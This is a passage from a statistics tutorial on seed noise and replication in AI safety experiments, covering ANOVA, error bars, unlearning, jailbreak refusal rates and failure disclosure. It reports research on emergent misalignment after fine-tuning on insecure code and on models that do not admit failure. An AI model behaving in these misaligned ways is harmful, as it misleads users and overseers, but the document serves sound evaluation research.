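Those intervals are as wide as they would be if all 25 measurements were independent. In the filtered arm, however, 55% of the variance came from the training seed. An interval based on that arm's five training runs would be more than twice as wide, from about 15% to 20.5%. It would still lie below the interval for the unfiltered arm, so the conclusion that filtering helped still holds, but the gap between the intervals would be much smaller.

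### What error bars over questions cover

Researchers typically focus only on a model's average score. Anthropic recommends also reporting an error bar calculated over questions, because it treats a benchmark's questions as a sample from a larger "question universe". The error bar shows how far the score might be from the average over that universe.

Suppose a model answers $n$ independently drawn prompts $K$ times each, and let $p$ be its probability of complying with a given prompt. The variance of its average score is

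$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(p) + \frac{1}{K}E[p(1-p)]\right)$$

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which used 200 prompts and sampled eight responses to each prompt from each model, gives the terms in brackets. The first term reflects differences between prompts, because the model complies with some more readily than others. The second reflects differences between responses to the same prompt. Sampling eight responses per prompt instead of one divides the second term by eight but does not change the first.

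For a baseline model that complies with 31% of 440 prompts, answering each once, the 95% error bar is 4.3 points either way. With 4,400 prompts it is 1.4 points. This is the right error bar for a developer who wants to know how often this particular model would comply with similar requests, but it doesn't show how often another model trained from the same recipe would comply. Wang notes that evaluators could measure training-seed noise by changing the seed and collecting the answers again, but that requires more training.

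*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) computed its error bars by resampling the test questions, which leaves out the variance from retraining because the trained models stay the same. To correct for this, the study estimated the spread between seeds from the conditions it had trained more than once, and added it to the error bars of the conditions it had trained only once. This is much better than leaving the variance out, but it assumes that every condition is equally noisy. That assumption does not hold for the image generators in *No Safe Dose*, where the standard deviation between training seeds was about 2 percentage points in the filtered arm and less than 0.2 in the other.

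### Sampling again when retraining costs too much

In *SHARD*, Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite sensitive requests into safer ones and use the rewrites to improve their own first answers. They tested this procedure in two ways, which call for different replicates. In the first test, finished models followed the procedure without further training. The researchers could apply it to each prompt separately, so a significance test over 4,206 prompts per model suits the claim.

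In the second test, they fine-tuned each of seven models on its own improved answers, and a judge model compared the fine-tuned models' answers with the original ones. The intervention was now a training run, and each model had only one. Tests over prompts still gave p-values below 0.01 for all seven models. This is good evidence that these fine-tuned models answer differently from the originals, but it doesn't show how repeating the fine-tuning would turn out.

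Manoranjan and colleagues did not have enough compute to retrain every model with several seeds, so they took two of the fine-tuned models and, without changing them, sampled responses to the same 50 prompts five times. Across the five runs, the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B won between 85.7% and 95.9% of its comparisons, and Phi-4 won between 66.0% and 75.5%. The researchers say that this measures sampling noise and does not replace retraining.

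The missing runs matter more when the difference is small. On the full test set, the fine-tuned Llama won 89.7% of comparisons and lost 9.1%, and only extraordinary seed noise could reverse that. The results were much closer for Qwen3.5 27B, which won 62.4% of comparisons after training on its own improved answers and 58.1% after training on answers from a larger model. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the four-point gap is weak evidence of which source of training data is better.

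The seven base models can also serve as replicates for testing the broader claim that the method helps language models in general. Fine-tuning made five of them more helpful and both Mistral models less helpful. On average, the share of wins exceeded the share of losses by 37 percentage points, but a 95% interval based on the seven models goes from −2 to 77. Even this interval may be too narrow, because the models come from only four families and models from the same family tend to respond alike.

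### Arms that start from one checkpoint

Post-training experiments usually start every run from the same pretrained checkpoint, as OpenAI's comparison of midtrained models did. To see what this does to the result, write the score of run $j$ in arm $i$, starting from checkpoint $c$, as

$$y_{icj} = \mu + \alpha_i + \gamma_c + \delta_{ic} + \varepsilon_{icj}$$

The new term $\gamma_c$ is the checkpoint's common effect, which raises or lowers the score equally in every arm. The interaction $\delta_{ic}$ is the amount by which intervention $i$ works better or worse on this checkpoint than it does on average. If arms A and B both start from checkpoint 1, the difference between their means is

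$$\bar y_A - \bar y_B = (\alpha_A - \alpha_B) + (\delta_{A1} - \delta_{B1}) + (\bar\varepsilon_A - \bar\varepsilon_B)$$

An advantage of sharing a checkpoint across arms is that its common effect cancels when the arms are compared. A checkpoint that happens to be unusually compliant makes all the arms look worse by the same amount.

The interaction $\delta_{i1}$ remains. For example, refusal training might work especially well on a checkpoint that happens to separate harmful from harmless requests clearly. More post-training runs reduce the error in each arm's mean, but every run in an arm has the same $\delta_{i1}$, so the data can't distinguish it from $\alpha_i$. If the ten invented runs all started from one checkpoint, the p-value of 0.048 would be evidence only that the three recipes differ on that checkpoint.

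That may be enough for a developer with one checkpoint to turn into a product, but a researcher who recommends the intervention to other developers should apply every intervention to several checkpoints. If the interaction varies independently in each arm with variance $\sigma_\delta^2$, it adds $2\sigma_\delta^2/P$ to the variance of the difference with $P$ checkpoints, and only adding checkpoints reduces that term.

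Giving each arm its own single checkpoint is worse. Suppose a developer pretrains one model on filtered text and another on unfiltered text, then post-trains each of them five times. There are ten finished models but only one replicate per arm. The checkpoint effects no longer cancel, and if filtering does nothing, the expected mean squares with $n$ post-training runs per arm are

$$E(MSW) = \sigma^2 \qquad\qquad E(MSB) = \sigma^2 + n\sigma_\gamma^2$$

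where $\sigma_\gamma^2$ is the variance between pretraining runs. If the two variances are equal, five runs per arm make MSB six times as large as MSW on average, with no effect of filtering at all. Ten runs per arm make it eleven times as large. The extra post-training runs make a false positive more likely, because they measure the difference between two particular checkpoints more and more precisely.

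### Why more unlearning runs cannot replace more trained models

Research on machine unlearning has the same problem. Unlearning methods try to remove the influence of certain training data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch, for example to delete personal data or undo data poisoning. Researchers commonly train one model, run the unlearning method on it three to ten times with different seeds, and report the average.

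Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, tested what this practice misses. They trained a small image classifier 75 times on each dataset and ran each unlearning method ten times on every trained model. They measured accuracy on the class the model should forget (forget accuracy) and on the classes it should keep (retain accuracy).

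Let $\sigma_{\text{train}}^2$ be the variance between trained models and $\sigma_{\text{unlearn}}^2$ the variance between unlearning runs on the same trained model. The average of $J$ unlearning runs on one trained model has variance $\sigma_{\text{train}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{unlearn}}^2/J$, because all $J$ runs share the luck of that model. Averaging over $I$ independently trained models divides the whole expression by $I$:

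$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma_{\text{train}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{unlearn}}^2}{J}\right) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{total}}^2}{I}\left(\text{ICC} + \frac{1-\text{ICC}}{J}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{total}}^2$ is the sum of the two variances, and the ICC is the share of it that lies between trained models. With one trained model, the variance cannot fall below $\sigma_{\text{train}}^2$, no matter how many unlearning runs are done.

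The table gives average ICCs for forgetting a whole class and for forgetting a subclass, such as one kind of animal within a broader group. Lanyon and colleagues found an error in the reference code for two methods, SSD and LFSSD, that made the methods' results depend on how the data were shuffled. They tested both the original and the corrected code.

| Unlearning method | Class, forget accuracy | Class, retain accuracy | Subclass, forget accuracy | Subclass, retain accuracy |
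|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, original | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| SSD, corrected | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LFSSD, original | – | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| LFSSD, corrected | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bad Teacher | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| UNSIR | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Random Labels | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.35 |

(A dash means that forget accuracy barely varied, so the ICC has no useful value.)

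The corrected SSD always turns the same trained model into the same unlearned model, so its ICC is 1. Repeating it on one trained model would produce an error bar of zero, but between trained models the variance of its forget accuracy for whole classes averaged 455 squared percentage points, a standard deviation of about 21 points.

UNSIR is a more typical case. For whole classes, the variance of its forget accuracy averaged 38.6 between trained models and 22.9 between unlearning runs on the same model. The result of one unlearning run on one trained model therefore has a standard deviation of 7.8 points. Averaging ten unlearning runs on that model reduces it to 6.4, and averaging more cannot reduce it below 6.2. Averaging over ten trained models, with one unlearning run each, reduces it to 2.5.

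Extra unlearning runs help more with Random Labels, which retrains the model on wrong labels for the data it should forget. When Random Labels was used to remove a subclass, the variance of forget accuracy was 7.2 between trained models and 43.4 between unlearning runs. Averaging ten unlearning runs on one trained model cuts the standard deviation from 7.1 to 3.4 points, but no number of runs on that model can bring it below 2.7. Unlearning also tends to take much less compute than training, so repeating it can be worthwhile even where the ICC is fairly high.

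These numbers come from small image classifiers. In a further check on a one-billion-parameter language model with five training seeds, the scores of some methods covered nearly the whole possible range. That check had only one unlearning run per trained model, so it can't separate training noise from unlearning noise. All five training runs also started from the same pretrained model and fine-tuned it in about ten minutes, so they repeat only the fine-tuning.

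### Different seeds, identical models

Runs with different seeds may not be separate replicates. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared post-training methods by how well they taught language models to solve school mathematics problems. Li's training program shuffled its data with a standard component of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. That component uses seed 0 unless the program sets another, and Li's program didn't. Every run also started from the same pretrained weights, so runs that differed only in their seed performed exactly the same training.

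A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with DPO, a method that uses pairs of better and worse answers, scored 51.18% with each of three seeds. In an analysis of variance, such runs contribute nothing to the within-group sum of squares. If the runs in every arm are copies of one another, this sum is zero and any difference between the arms' means, however small, gives an infinite F ratio.

Li noticed the fault, fixed it and retrained with the same three seeds. DPO now scored 49.58, 49.43 and 48.22%, all below the earlier score that had looked perfectly reproducible. SimPO, a related method, scored 43.44% before the fix and 36.85, 38.06 and 41.09% after it. The ranking of the five methods Li retrained at this size did not change.

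The fault also casts doubt on the study's larger experiment, which trained 20 variants of DPO five times each and found none significantly better than the original. Twelve of the variants ended with the same training loss in all five runs. For each of these variants, the five runs may count as only one replicate, and it is unclear what the spread in their test scores measures. Researchers can catch such a fault by checking that runs with different seeds end with different weights, especially when a score repeats to the last decimal.

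### Pairing runs by seed

Researchers often train every arm with the same list of seeds and then compare the runs that share a seed. The hope is that a lucky seed helps both arms and that its luck disappears from the difference. With $n$ pairs, the variance of the difference between two arm means is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar y_A - \bar y_B) = \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{n}$$

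where $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores of paired runs. Pairing removes noise only if $\rho$ is positive. It also has a cost, because $n$ differences have $n-1$ degrees of freedom, while two separate groups of $n$ runs have $2(n-1)$.

Scores from paired runs are likely to be positively correlated when the runs share something that strongly affects the score, such as the trained model that two unlearning methods start from or the checkpoint that two kinds of refusal training start from. With several such models or checkpoints, pairing removes the effect that each one has on both of its runs. Runs may also resemble each other if they have the same starting weights and see nearly the same data in the same order.

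Using the same seed number guarantees none of this. If data filtering removes some documents, the same seed shuffles a different list, so the data order changes. Networks of different shapes get different starting weights from the same seed. Even with identical starting weights and data order, same-seed reruns by Chang and colleagues gave results barely more similar than runs with different seeds.

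Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained two small game-playing agents, one with memory and one without, on the same 30 seeds. Each agent was tested on 64 maps, but Reveron-Fonseca treats the training seed as the unit of analysis because "maps are not replicates". The agent with memory succeeded 25.1 percentage points more often (95% interval 20.8 to 29.5). The standard deviations between seeds were 8.7 and 8.2 points for the two agents, so the 30 paired differences would have a standard deviation of 12.0 points if runs sharing a seed were no more alike than runs with different seeds. The published interval implies about 12.2. Pairing by seed therefore did not make the estimate more precise, which is unsurprising because the two networks have different shapes.

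Repeating evaluations helped only a little in that study too. Reveron-Fonseca estimates that detecting a true gap of 5 points would take 43 pairs of runs with one evaluation each, or 36 pairs with three evaluations each.

The same check is possible on Li's retrained language models, because every method used seeds 42, 123 and 456. KTO, a method that trains on answers marked good or bad, beat DPO by an average of 2.1 points. Pairing the runs by seed lowers the standard error of that difference from 1.3 to 0.9. But it also cuts the degrees of freedom from four to two, so the 95% interval widens slightly, from ±3.7 points to ±3.9. For the difference between KTO and SimPO, pairing raises the standard error from 1.8 to 2.3, because KTO scored worst on the seed where SimPO scored best. Three seeds are too few to tell whether either pattern would hold with more seeds.

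Having different numbers of runs in each arm limits pairing further. In the invented example, at most two seeds could appear in all three arms, so a fully paired comparison would discard at least four of the ten runs. Researchers should decide whether to pair runs before they see any scores, because choosing the analysis with the smaller p-value makes false positives more common.

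## How far safety scores move between repeated runs

In the invented example, the scores of runs from the same recipe had a standard deviation of about 2.3 percentage points. The F ratio depends heavily on that number, because tripling it would make the within-arm mean square nine times as large. In published experiments that repeated the training, the standard deviation ranged from about 2 to about 35 points, depending mostly on which behaviour the benchmark measures.

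### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Fine-tuning a model on harmless instruction data can weaken its refusals. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* examines how reproducible this effect is, using two small open models (Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B) and two such datasets (Dolly and Alpaca). Each combination of model and dataset has five runs with different seeds. The harmfulness score is the share of 440 harmful requests that a model fulfils.

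The widest spread came from Llama fine-tuned on Dolly for four epochs, or passes through the data. Its harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across five seeds. Five normally distributed values span 2.3 standard deviations on average, so this range suggests a standard deviation of about 0.04. The typical standard deviation is probably lower, since this combination varied the most. The models also appear to have answered at temperature 0.7, which adds sampling noise.

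Fine-tuning raised harmfulness well above the original model's level in every combination, so that finding doesn't depend on the choice of seed. The fine-tuned Llama models were also more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at zero, but this effect was smaller, and the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with one run at each temperature could have concluded the opposite.

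### 150 models from 25 data recipes

Chang and colleagues repeated both pretraining and post-training for every data recipe, so they can separate the noise that comes from pretraining from the noise that comes from post-training. A model's vulnerability is its average rate of failing to refuse jailbreak prompts.

With two post-trained models per pretraining run and six per recipe, the expected mean squares are

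$$E(MS_{\text{post}}) = \sigma_P^2 \qquad E(MS_{\text{pre}}) = \sigma_P^2 + 2\sigma_B^2 \qquad E(MS_{\text{recipe}}) = \sigma_P^2 + 2\sigma_B^2 + 6\sigma_R^2$$

where $\sigma_P^2$, $\sigma_B^2$ and $\sigma_R^2$ are the variance components for the post-training seed, the pretraining run and the recipe. Subtracting each mean square from the next and dividing by 2 or 6 isolates the components.

| Source of variation | Share of variance | 95% interval | Standard deviation (points) |
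|---|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12–70% | 3.5 |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 16–59% | 2.7 |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11–37% | 2.1 |

(The shares include a correction for the judge's errors; the standard deviations do not.)

The recipes clearly differ as a group. With pretraining runs as the replicates, the F ratio is the recipe mean square divided by the pretraining mean square. The published figures imply an F of about 4.8 with 24 and 50 degrees of freedom, above the threshold of about 1.7 for $p < 0.05$.

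Comparing one model from each of two recipes is an unreliable way to tell which recipe is safer. Vulnerability varies among models trained with the same recipe by a standard deviation of 3.4 points, about as much as the recipes differ from each other. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, the order contradicted the six-model averages 23.4% of the time. The rate was 45% when the averages were less than a point apart and 0.6% when they were at least eight points apart.

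The interval for the recipe's share is wide largely because of one recipe, a filtered version of the DCLM web corpus. Its models had an average vulnerability of 66%, while the averages for the other 24 recipes were between 46% and 58%. Leaving this recipe out, with the run variances unchanged, lowers the recipe's share from about half to about a quarter.

The shares also depend on the judge. With a second automatic judge, the recipe's share fell to 23% and the pretraining run's rose to 49%, because the recipes' scores were closer together. The noise hardly changed, with standard deviations of 2.4 points between pretraining runs and 1.8 between post-training seeds. The standard deviation in points is therefore more useful than the share as a noise estimate for another experiment.

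Changing the safety data had a much larger effect than changing the seed. Chang and colleagues replaced the 110,800 safety examples with the same number from other public datasets and repeated post-training with one recipe. Average vulnerability fell from 49% to 25%, although they had expected it to rise. All twelve models trained on the original safety data scored at least 46%, so one run per arm would have been enough to reveal this difference.

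### Refusing harmful and harmless requests

For the same recipe, Chang and colleagues post-trained each pretraining run with four seeds and published all twelve scores. This allows a one-way analysis of variance with pretraining runs as the groups. Answering harmless prompts is desirable, so a higher score in the last two columns is better.

| Pretraining run | Jailbreaks not refused (%) | Mean | Harmless prompts answered (%) | Mean |
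|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9, 47.5, 51.2, 46.9 | 48.4 | 60.1, 56.6, 64.2, 61.1 | 60.5 |
| 2 | 48.2, 50.6, 49.7, 46.8 | 48.8 | 71.2, 74.1, 73.0, 68.8 | 71.8 |
| 3 | 46.3, 49.5, 51.0, 50.8 | 49.4 | 67.3, 67.4, 68.1, 68.6 | 67.9 |

For jailbreaks, MSB is 1.06 and MSW is 3.74, so F is 0.28 and $p$ is 0.76. For harmless prompts, MSB is 131 and MSW is 5.18, so F is 25 and $p$ is about 0.0002. The pretraining run had no detectable effect on how often these models complied with jailbreaks, but it changed the rate at which they answered harmless prompts by up to 11 points.

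The same pattern holds across all 25 recipes. On harmless prompts, the pretraining run accounts for 72% of the variance and the recipe for 12%. The standard deviation between pretraining runs is 4.1 points, so a developer with one pretraining run per arm could easily mistake this noise for a change in needless refusals.

### The same average from different jailbreaks

Two models with the same vulnerability may fail on different prompts. The earlier correlations between models came from one recipe. The table gives averages over all 25 recipes, corrected for sampling noise, and also includes pairs of models from different recipes.

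| What two models share | Average correlation across prompts |
|---|---|
| Recipe and pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Recipe only | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

The pretraining run affects the correlation between models across prompts far more than the recipe does, even though the recipe explains more of the variance in average vulnerability. Both results can hold because a uniform shift doesn't change a correlation. If a recipe makes a model ten points more vulnerable to every prompt, its average rises by ten points but its correlation with other models stays the same. A new pretraining run makes some prompts more effective and others less so, and much of this change cancels out in the average.

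This difference matters in practice to people who attack models to find their weaknesses. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the most effective against one model was also the most effective against the other in 67% of model pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs that shared just the training recipe.

The same-seed reruns described earlier show that a shared seed does not explain why two such models are alike. Test runs that started from identical weights already differed after the first training step. By the end of pretraining, the distance between each rerun's weights and the original's was about 94% of the distance between the original's and those of a run with another seed. Chang and colleagues also pretrained one model that shared only its starting weights with the original run, and another that shared only its data order. The correlation was 0.822 in both cases, compared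 with 0.823 for models that shared neither.

### Admitting failure after reinforcement learning

Seed noise can be much larger for a behaviour that training doesn't reward. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied failure disclosure, where a model acknowledges that it has failed to solve a problem. They first used examples to teach small open models to do this, then applied reinforcement learning on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining four numbers to reach a target. The reinforcement learning rewarded only correct solutions.

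Feng and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning up to 20 times per setting from the same starting model and counted each run as one observation. They also tried a second task, finding the shortest path through a grid, and a second training algorithm, PPO.

| Model and task | Runs | Problems solved (%) | Standard deviation | Failures disclosed (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
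| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 20 | 34–49 | 4.7 | 26–90 | 18.5 |
| OLMo-2-1B, Countdown | 20 | 38–49 | 3.4 | 7–90 | 25.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, shortest path | 20 | 46–61 | 4.4 | 0–99 | 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 19 | 15–56 | 12.2 | 0–77 | 28.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown with PPO | 8 | 23–26 | 1.3 | 67–81 | 4.7 |

In the first setting, the starting model disclosed 68% of its failures, and the 20 trained models disclosed 63% on average. Ten of the trained models ended above the starting level and ten below. Depending on the run, a researcher with only one of them could have reported that reinforcement learning makes models disclose far more or far fewer of their failures.

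Tiny rounding differences were enough to cause large changes in disclosure. Feng and colleagues kept the seed fixed and changed only how the program split each batch of training examples into smaller pieces. The splits are mathematically equivalent but lead to different rounding. Disclosure ranged from 19% to 85% across six splits. Repeating a run with the same split on the same type of GPU reproduced it exactly.

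The runs also kept diverging as training continued. The standard deviation of disclosure was 6 points after 15 steps, 14 after 150 and 18.5 after 300. A run's rank at step 150 barely predicted its rank at step 300 (rank correlation 0.14). When Feng and colleagues restored one saved training state from step 150 and continued it ten times with different sampling, the results at step 300 ranged from 11% to 88%. That was the widest range in eight such tests, and the median standard deviation among continuations was 10 points.

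### Emergent misalignment with two seeds

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested whether fine-tuning on insecure code makes models broadly misaligned. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, using two seeds each. A judge scored the alignment of the models' completions from 0 to 10. The effect of the insecure code is the difference between the two versions' average scores.

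Only two of the 12 models showed a significant effect with both seeds. Three showed it with one seed and seven with neither. An asterisk marks a significant effect.

| Model | Seed 100 | Seed 200 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06* | 4.42* | 3.74 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29* | 1.82 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06* | 1.53 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02* | 1.21* | 1.12 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00* | 0.67 |

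A significant result with one seed and a nonsignificant one with another don't establish that the two runs differ, so these results don't show that the effect appears in some runs and not in others. All ten effects in the table point in the same direction, and the largest gap between seeds is for DeepSeek-V3.1, which counts as consistent.

Analysis of variance would pool the seed noise across the five models instead of testing each seed separately. The variance of two values is half their squared difference. Averaging these variances over the models and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.66 points on the ten-point scale, with five degrees of freedom. A two-seed average would need to exceed about 1.2 points to be significant. The averages for Llama-3.1-70B and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base exceed this threshold, although Schreiber and Goldstein class both models as inconsistent. The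 average for Qwen3-235B, which they class as consistent, falls just below it.

This is only a rough check. The noise may differ between models, and all five models are in the table because each had at least one seed with a significant effect. Still, the check suggests that two seeds are too few to sort models into consistent and inconsistent ones. The replication is better evidence that the size of the effect varies between runs than that emergent misalignment appears in some runs and not in others.

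### A small effect of the seed number

The training seed seems to matter less in one study of agents that use websites. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter agent to correct specific mistakes, such as continuing to click after placing an order, and found that the seed explained at most 10% of the variance in their results. However, their score is the share of test screens on which the agent takes the right action, so it measures task competence, not safety.

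For each of three mistakes, Sahu and Pandey collected three separate batches of training data and trained on every batch with eight seeds. Their published standard deviations imply these shares of the variance:

| Mistake | Data batch | Training seed | Other differences between runs | Test screens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not stopping after an order | 16% | 8% | 53% | 23% |
| Filling in the wrong field | 21% | 9% | 35% | 35% |
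| Not selecting a search filter | 48% | 10% | 34% | 7% |

The seed's share is small because, in this design, it covers only the effect that a seed number has on all three batches alike. If seed 3 gives a good run on one batch and a bad run on another, that variation goes into the fourth column, together with randomness that no seed controls. Sahu and Pandey trained one configuration twice without changing anything, and its score went from 0.05 to 0.86.

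Seed noise therefore includes both the third and fourth columns, which together make up 44 to 60% of the variance, with a standard deviation of about 15 to 25 points. The study is good evidence that no seed number is reliably lucky, but that doesn't mean a single run is enough.

If an intervention involves collecting new training examples, the data batch is another source of noise, so a researcher has to collect a new batch for each repeat. For the search filter, Sahu and Pandey measured a standard deviation of 36 points when they used new batches and 18 points when they used subsets of a single batch.

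### When the test set creates the noise

Scores can differ between runs even when none of the models is better than the others. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times for each of several training lengths. After full training, accuracy on the 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points. But runs that did well on one half of the test images did almost no better than average on the other half.

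Suppose that a fraction $\varepsilon_i$ of all runs misclassify image $i$, and that a run's error on one image says nothing about its errors on the others. Each run then resembles a series of $n$ biased coin flips, and the variance of its error rate is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

For Jordan's classifiers, this predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the observed 0.149. Jordan proves that the excess variance (observed minus predicted), multiplied by $n/(n-1)$, is an unbiased estimate of the real variance in accuracy on an unlimited supply of new images of the same kind. This gives a standard deviation of only 0.033 points.

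Almost all of the variation between these classifiers is measurement error ($m$ in the formula for the gap between two models), and almost none is run luck ($r$). It still counts as noise when researchers compare arms on the same test set, so an F test correctly includes it in MSW. Because it is mostly measurement error, researchers could reduce it by adding test questions as well as by adding runs.

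A similar check works on published safety results. The coin-flip variance, which is the noise from independent luck on each prompt, can't exceed $\bar p(1-\bar p)/n$, where $\bar p$ is the average score.

| Score | Prompts | Observed standard deviation (points) | Most that independent luck could produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness after fine-tuning, widest case | 440 | about 4 | 2.0 |
| Vulnerability to jailbreaks, one recipe | 3,212 | 3.4 | 0.9 |
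| Countdown problems solved | 100 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Countdown failures disclosed | 22 to 35 failures per run | 23.5 | about 11 |

The last two rows come from the same 20 models on the same 100 problems. Jordan's argument could explain all the variation in how many problems the models solve, but not the variation in how often they admit failure. Disclosure still ranged from 12% to 88% on 80 problems outside Feng and colleagues' main test, so the result doesn't depend on which problems they chose for that test.

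The jailbreak scores also vary too much for Jordan's explanation to hold. The limit of 0.9 points is too strict because many of the prompts share a template, but it would rise only to about 2.1 points even if luck made all the prompts with the same template succeed or fail together. Most of the variation therefore reflects real differences between models, which a longer list of similar jailbreaks would not remove.

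The fine-tuning result is less clear, and alone it is weak evidence of a real difference between seeds. Its spread is twice the limit, but it is the widest of 20 combinations of model, dataset and number of epochs. If independent chance variation were as large as the limit allows, the probability that at least one of the 20 would show a nine-point range would be about one in five.

Jordan found exceptions among ordinary models too. BERT-large, an older language model whose fine-tuning is known to be unstable, had a standard deviation of 2.24 points on its test set before the correction and 2.08 after it. Real differences between runs were also larger when the test images differed from the training images. For classifiers trained on photographs, the corrected standard deviation was 0.034 points on photographs and 0.257 on sketches. Jailbreak prompts are designed to be unlike ordinary requests,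 so real differences may often be larger on safety tests too, though Jordan did not test this.

Ordinary benchmarks of pretrained language models fit Jordan's account better. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten pretraining seeds at each of five model sizes, up to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was largely stable, except in two runs at the largest size whose training loss had suddenly spiked. The models still often chose different answers to individual questions. Scores for gender bias varied more, which van der Wal and colleagues attribute to small, unreliable benchmarks rather than real differences in bias. These models had no safety training, so the study provides no evidence about refusals.

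### Behaviours that training leaves open

Feng and colleagues suspected that a behaviour varies most across runs if training doesn't determine when it should occur. They tested this with a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question." When the training examples contained the phrase but no rule for using it, its frequency after reinforcement learning ranged from 0 to 90% across runs. With a marker in the prompt that showed whether to use the phrase, the model still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training in 19 of 20 runs.

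This would explain why jailbreak refusal, which safety examples teach directly, varies by only a few points while failure disclosure varies by 20 or more. Accuracy on the task that training rewards is usually steadier too, but the 7-billion-parameter model's solve rate had a standard deviation of 12 points, and changing the seed moved one Greek fine-tuning recipe's score by 7.7 points.

The amount of noise also depends on the stage of training. For refusals, supervised post-training adds about 2 points of noise and pretraining about 3 to 4. Pretraining also largely determines which jailbreaks work. Noise in a safety-relevant behaviour is largest when reinforcement learning rewards something else, and it can grow as training goes on. This noise was much smaller with PPO. Three runs each of other models, including Phi-4, showed no comparable spread in disclosure, but three runs per model are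 too few to rule it out.

Feng and colleagues also reduced the noise by penalising the model for drifting from its starting behaviour on failed attempts. In the smaller Countdown model, the penalty cut the standard deviation of disclosure from 18.9 to 8.9 points and left the average roughly unchanged. More predictable disclosure is a safety benefit, but an F test would probably miss it because it compares only the arms' means. The penalty also leaves the two arms with very different variances, which violates the test's assumption of equal variances.

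## What unequal numbers of runs change

Most of the analysis stays the same when the arms have different numbers of runs. SSB and SSW still add up exactly to the total sum of squares, and if the F test's three assumptions hold, a p-value of 0.048 from arms of five, three and two runs means the same as one from arms of equal size.

Unequal numbers of runs become a problem when the arms also differ in seed noise. Safety interventions can change the seed noise, as data filtering did in *No Safe Dose* and the drift penalty did in Feng and colleagues' experiments.

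### How run counts weight the comparison

An arm's number of runs determines how far it pulls the grand mean and how much its distance from that mean adds to SSB. A different way of writing SSB shows the effect on each pair of arms:

$$SSB = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i<j} n_i n_j\,(\bar y_i - \bar y_j)^2$$

Each pair contributes its squared difference, weighted by the product of the two run counts. The table applies this to the ten invented runs and gives the standard error of each difference, which is the typical distance between the measured difference and the true one.

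| Pair of arms | Gap (points) | Weight $n_i n_j/N$ | Part of SSB | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline and data filtering | 4 | 1.5 | 24.0 | 1.66 |
| Baseline and refusal training | 5 | 1.0 | 25.0 | 1.90 |
| Filtering and refusal training | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.07 |

The three parts add up to 49.6, as before. If the developer had trained two baseline models, three with filtering and five with refusal training, and had found the same three means and the same MSW, SSB would be 36.1, F would be 3.51 and the p-value would be 0.088. The recipes would differ just as much, but the runs would be distributed less well for detecting the largest gaps between them.

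Eta squared would also fall, from 0.58 to 0.50. Both eta squared and omega squared depend on how the runs are divided among the recipes, so two laboratories can test the same recipes and correctly report different shares of variation because one trained more baselines.

The standard errors come from the variance of a difference between two independent means:

$$\operatorname{SE}(\bar y_A - \bar y_B) = \sqrt{MSW\left(\frac{1}{n_A} + \frac{1}{n_B}\right)}$$

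The smaller arm contributes most of this sum. If MSW stayed the same, increasing the baseline runs from five to a hundred would lower the standard error of the gap between the baseline and refusal training from 1.90 to 1.62. Adding just one refusal-training run instead would lower it to 1.66.

### When small arms are noisier

Suppose no intervention has any effect, but arm $i$ has its own run variance $\sigma_i^2$. The mean of its $n_i$ runs then has variance $\sigma_i^2/n_i$. SSB equals $\sum_i n_i\bar\varepsilon_i^2 - N\bar\varepsilon^2$, because the arm means now differ only through their errors. The first sum averages $\sum_i \sigma_i^2$. The grand mean's error has variance $\sum_i n_i\sigma_i^2/N^2$, so the second term averages $\sum_i n_i\sigma_i^2/N$. Subtracting and dividing by the degrees of freedom gives

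$$E(MSB) = \frac{\sum_i (1 - n_i/N)\,\sigma_i^2}{k-1} \qquad\qquad E(MSW) = \frac{\sum_i (n_i - 1)\,\sigma_i^2}{N-k}$$

If the arms have the same true mean, the expected values of the between-arm mean square (MSB) and the within-arm mean square (MSW) are both weighted averages of the arms' variances. An arm with more runs gets less weight in MSB and more in MSW.
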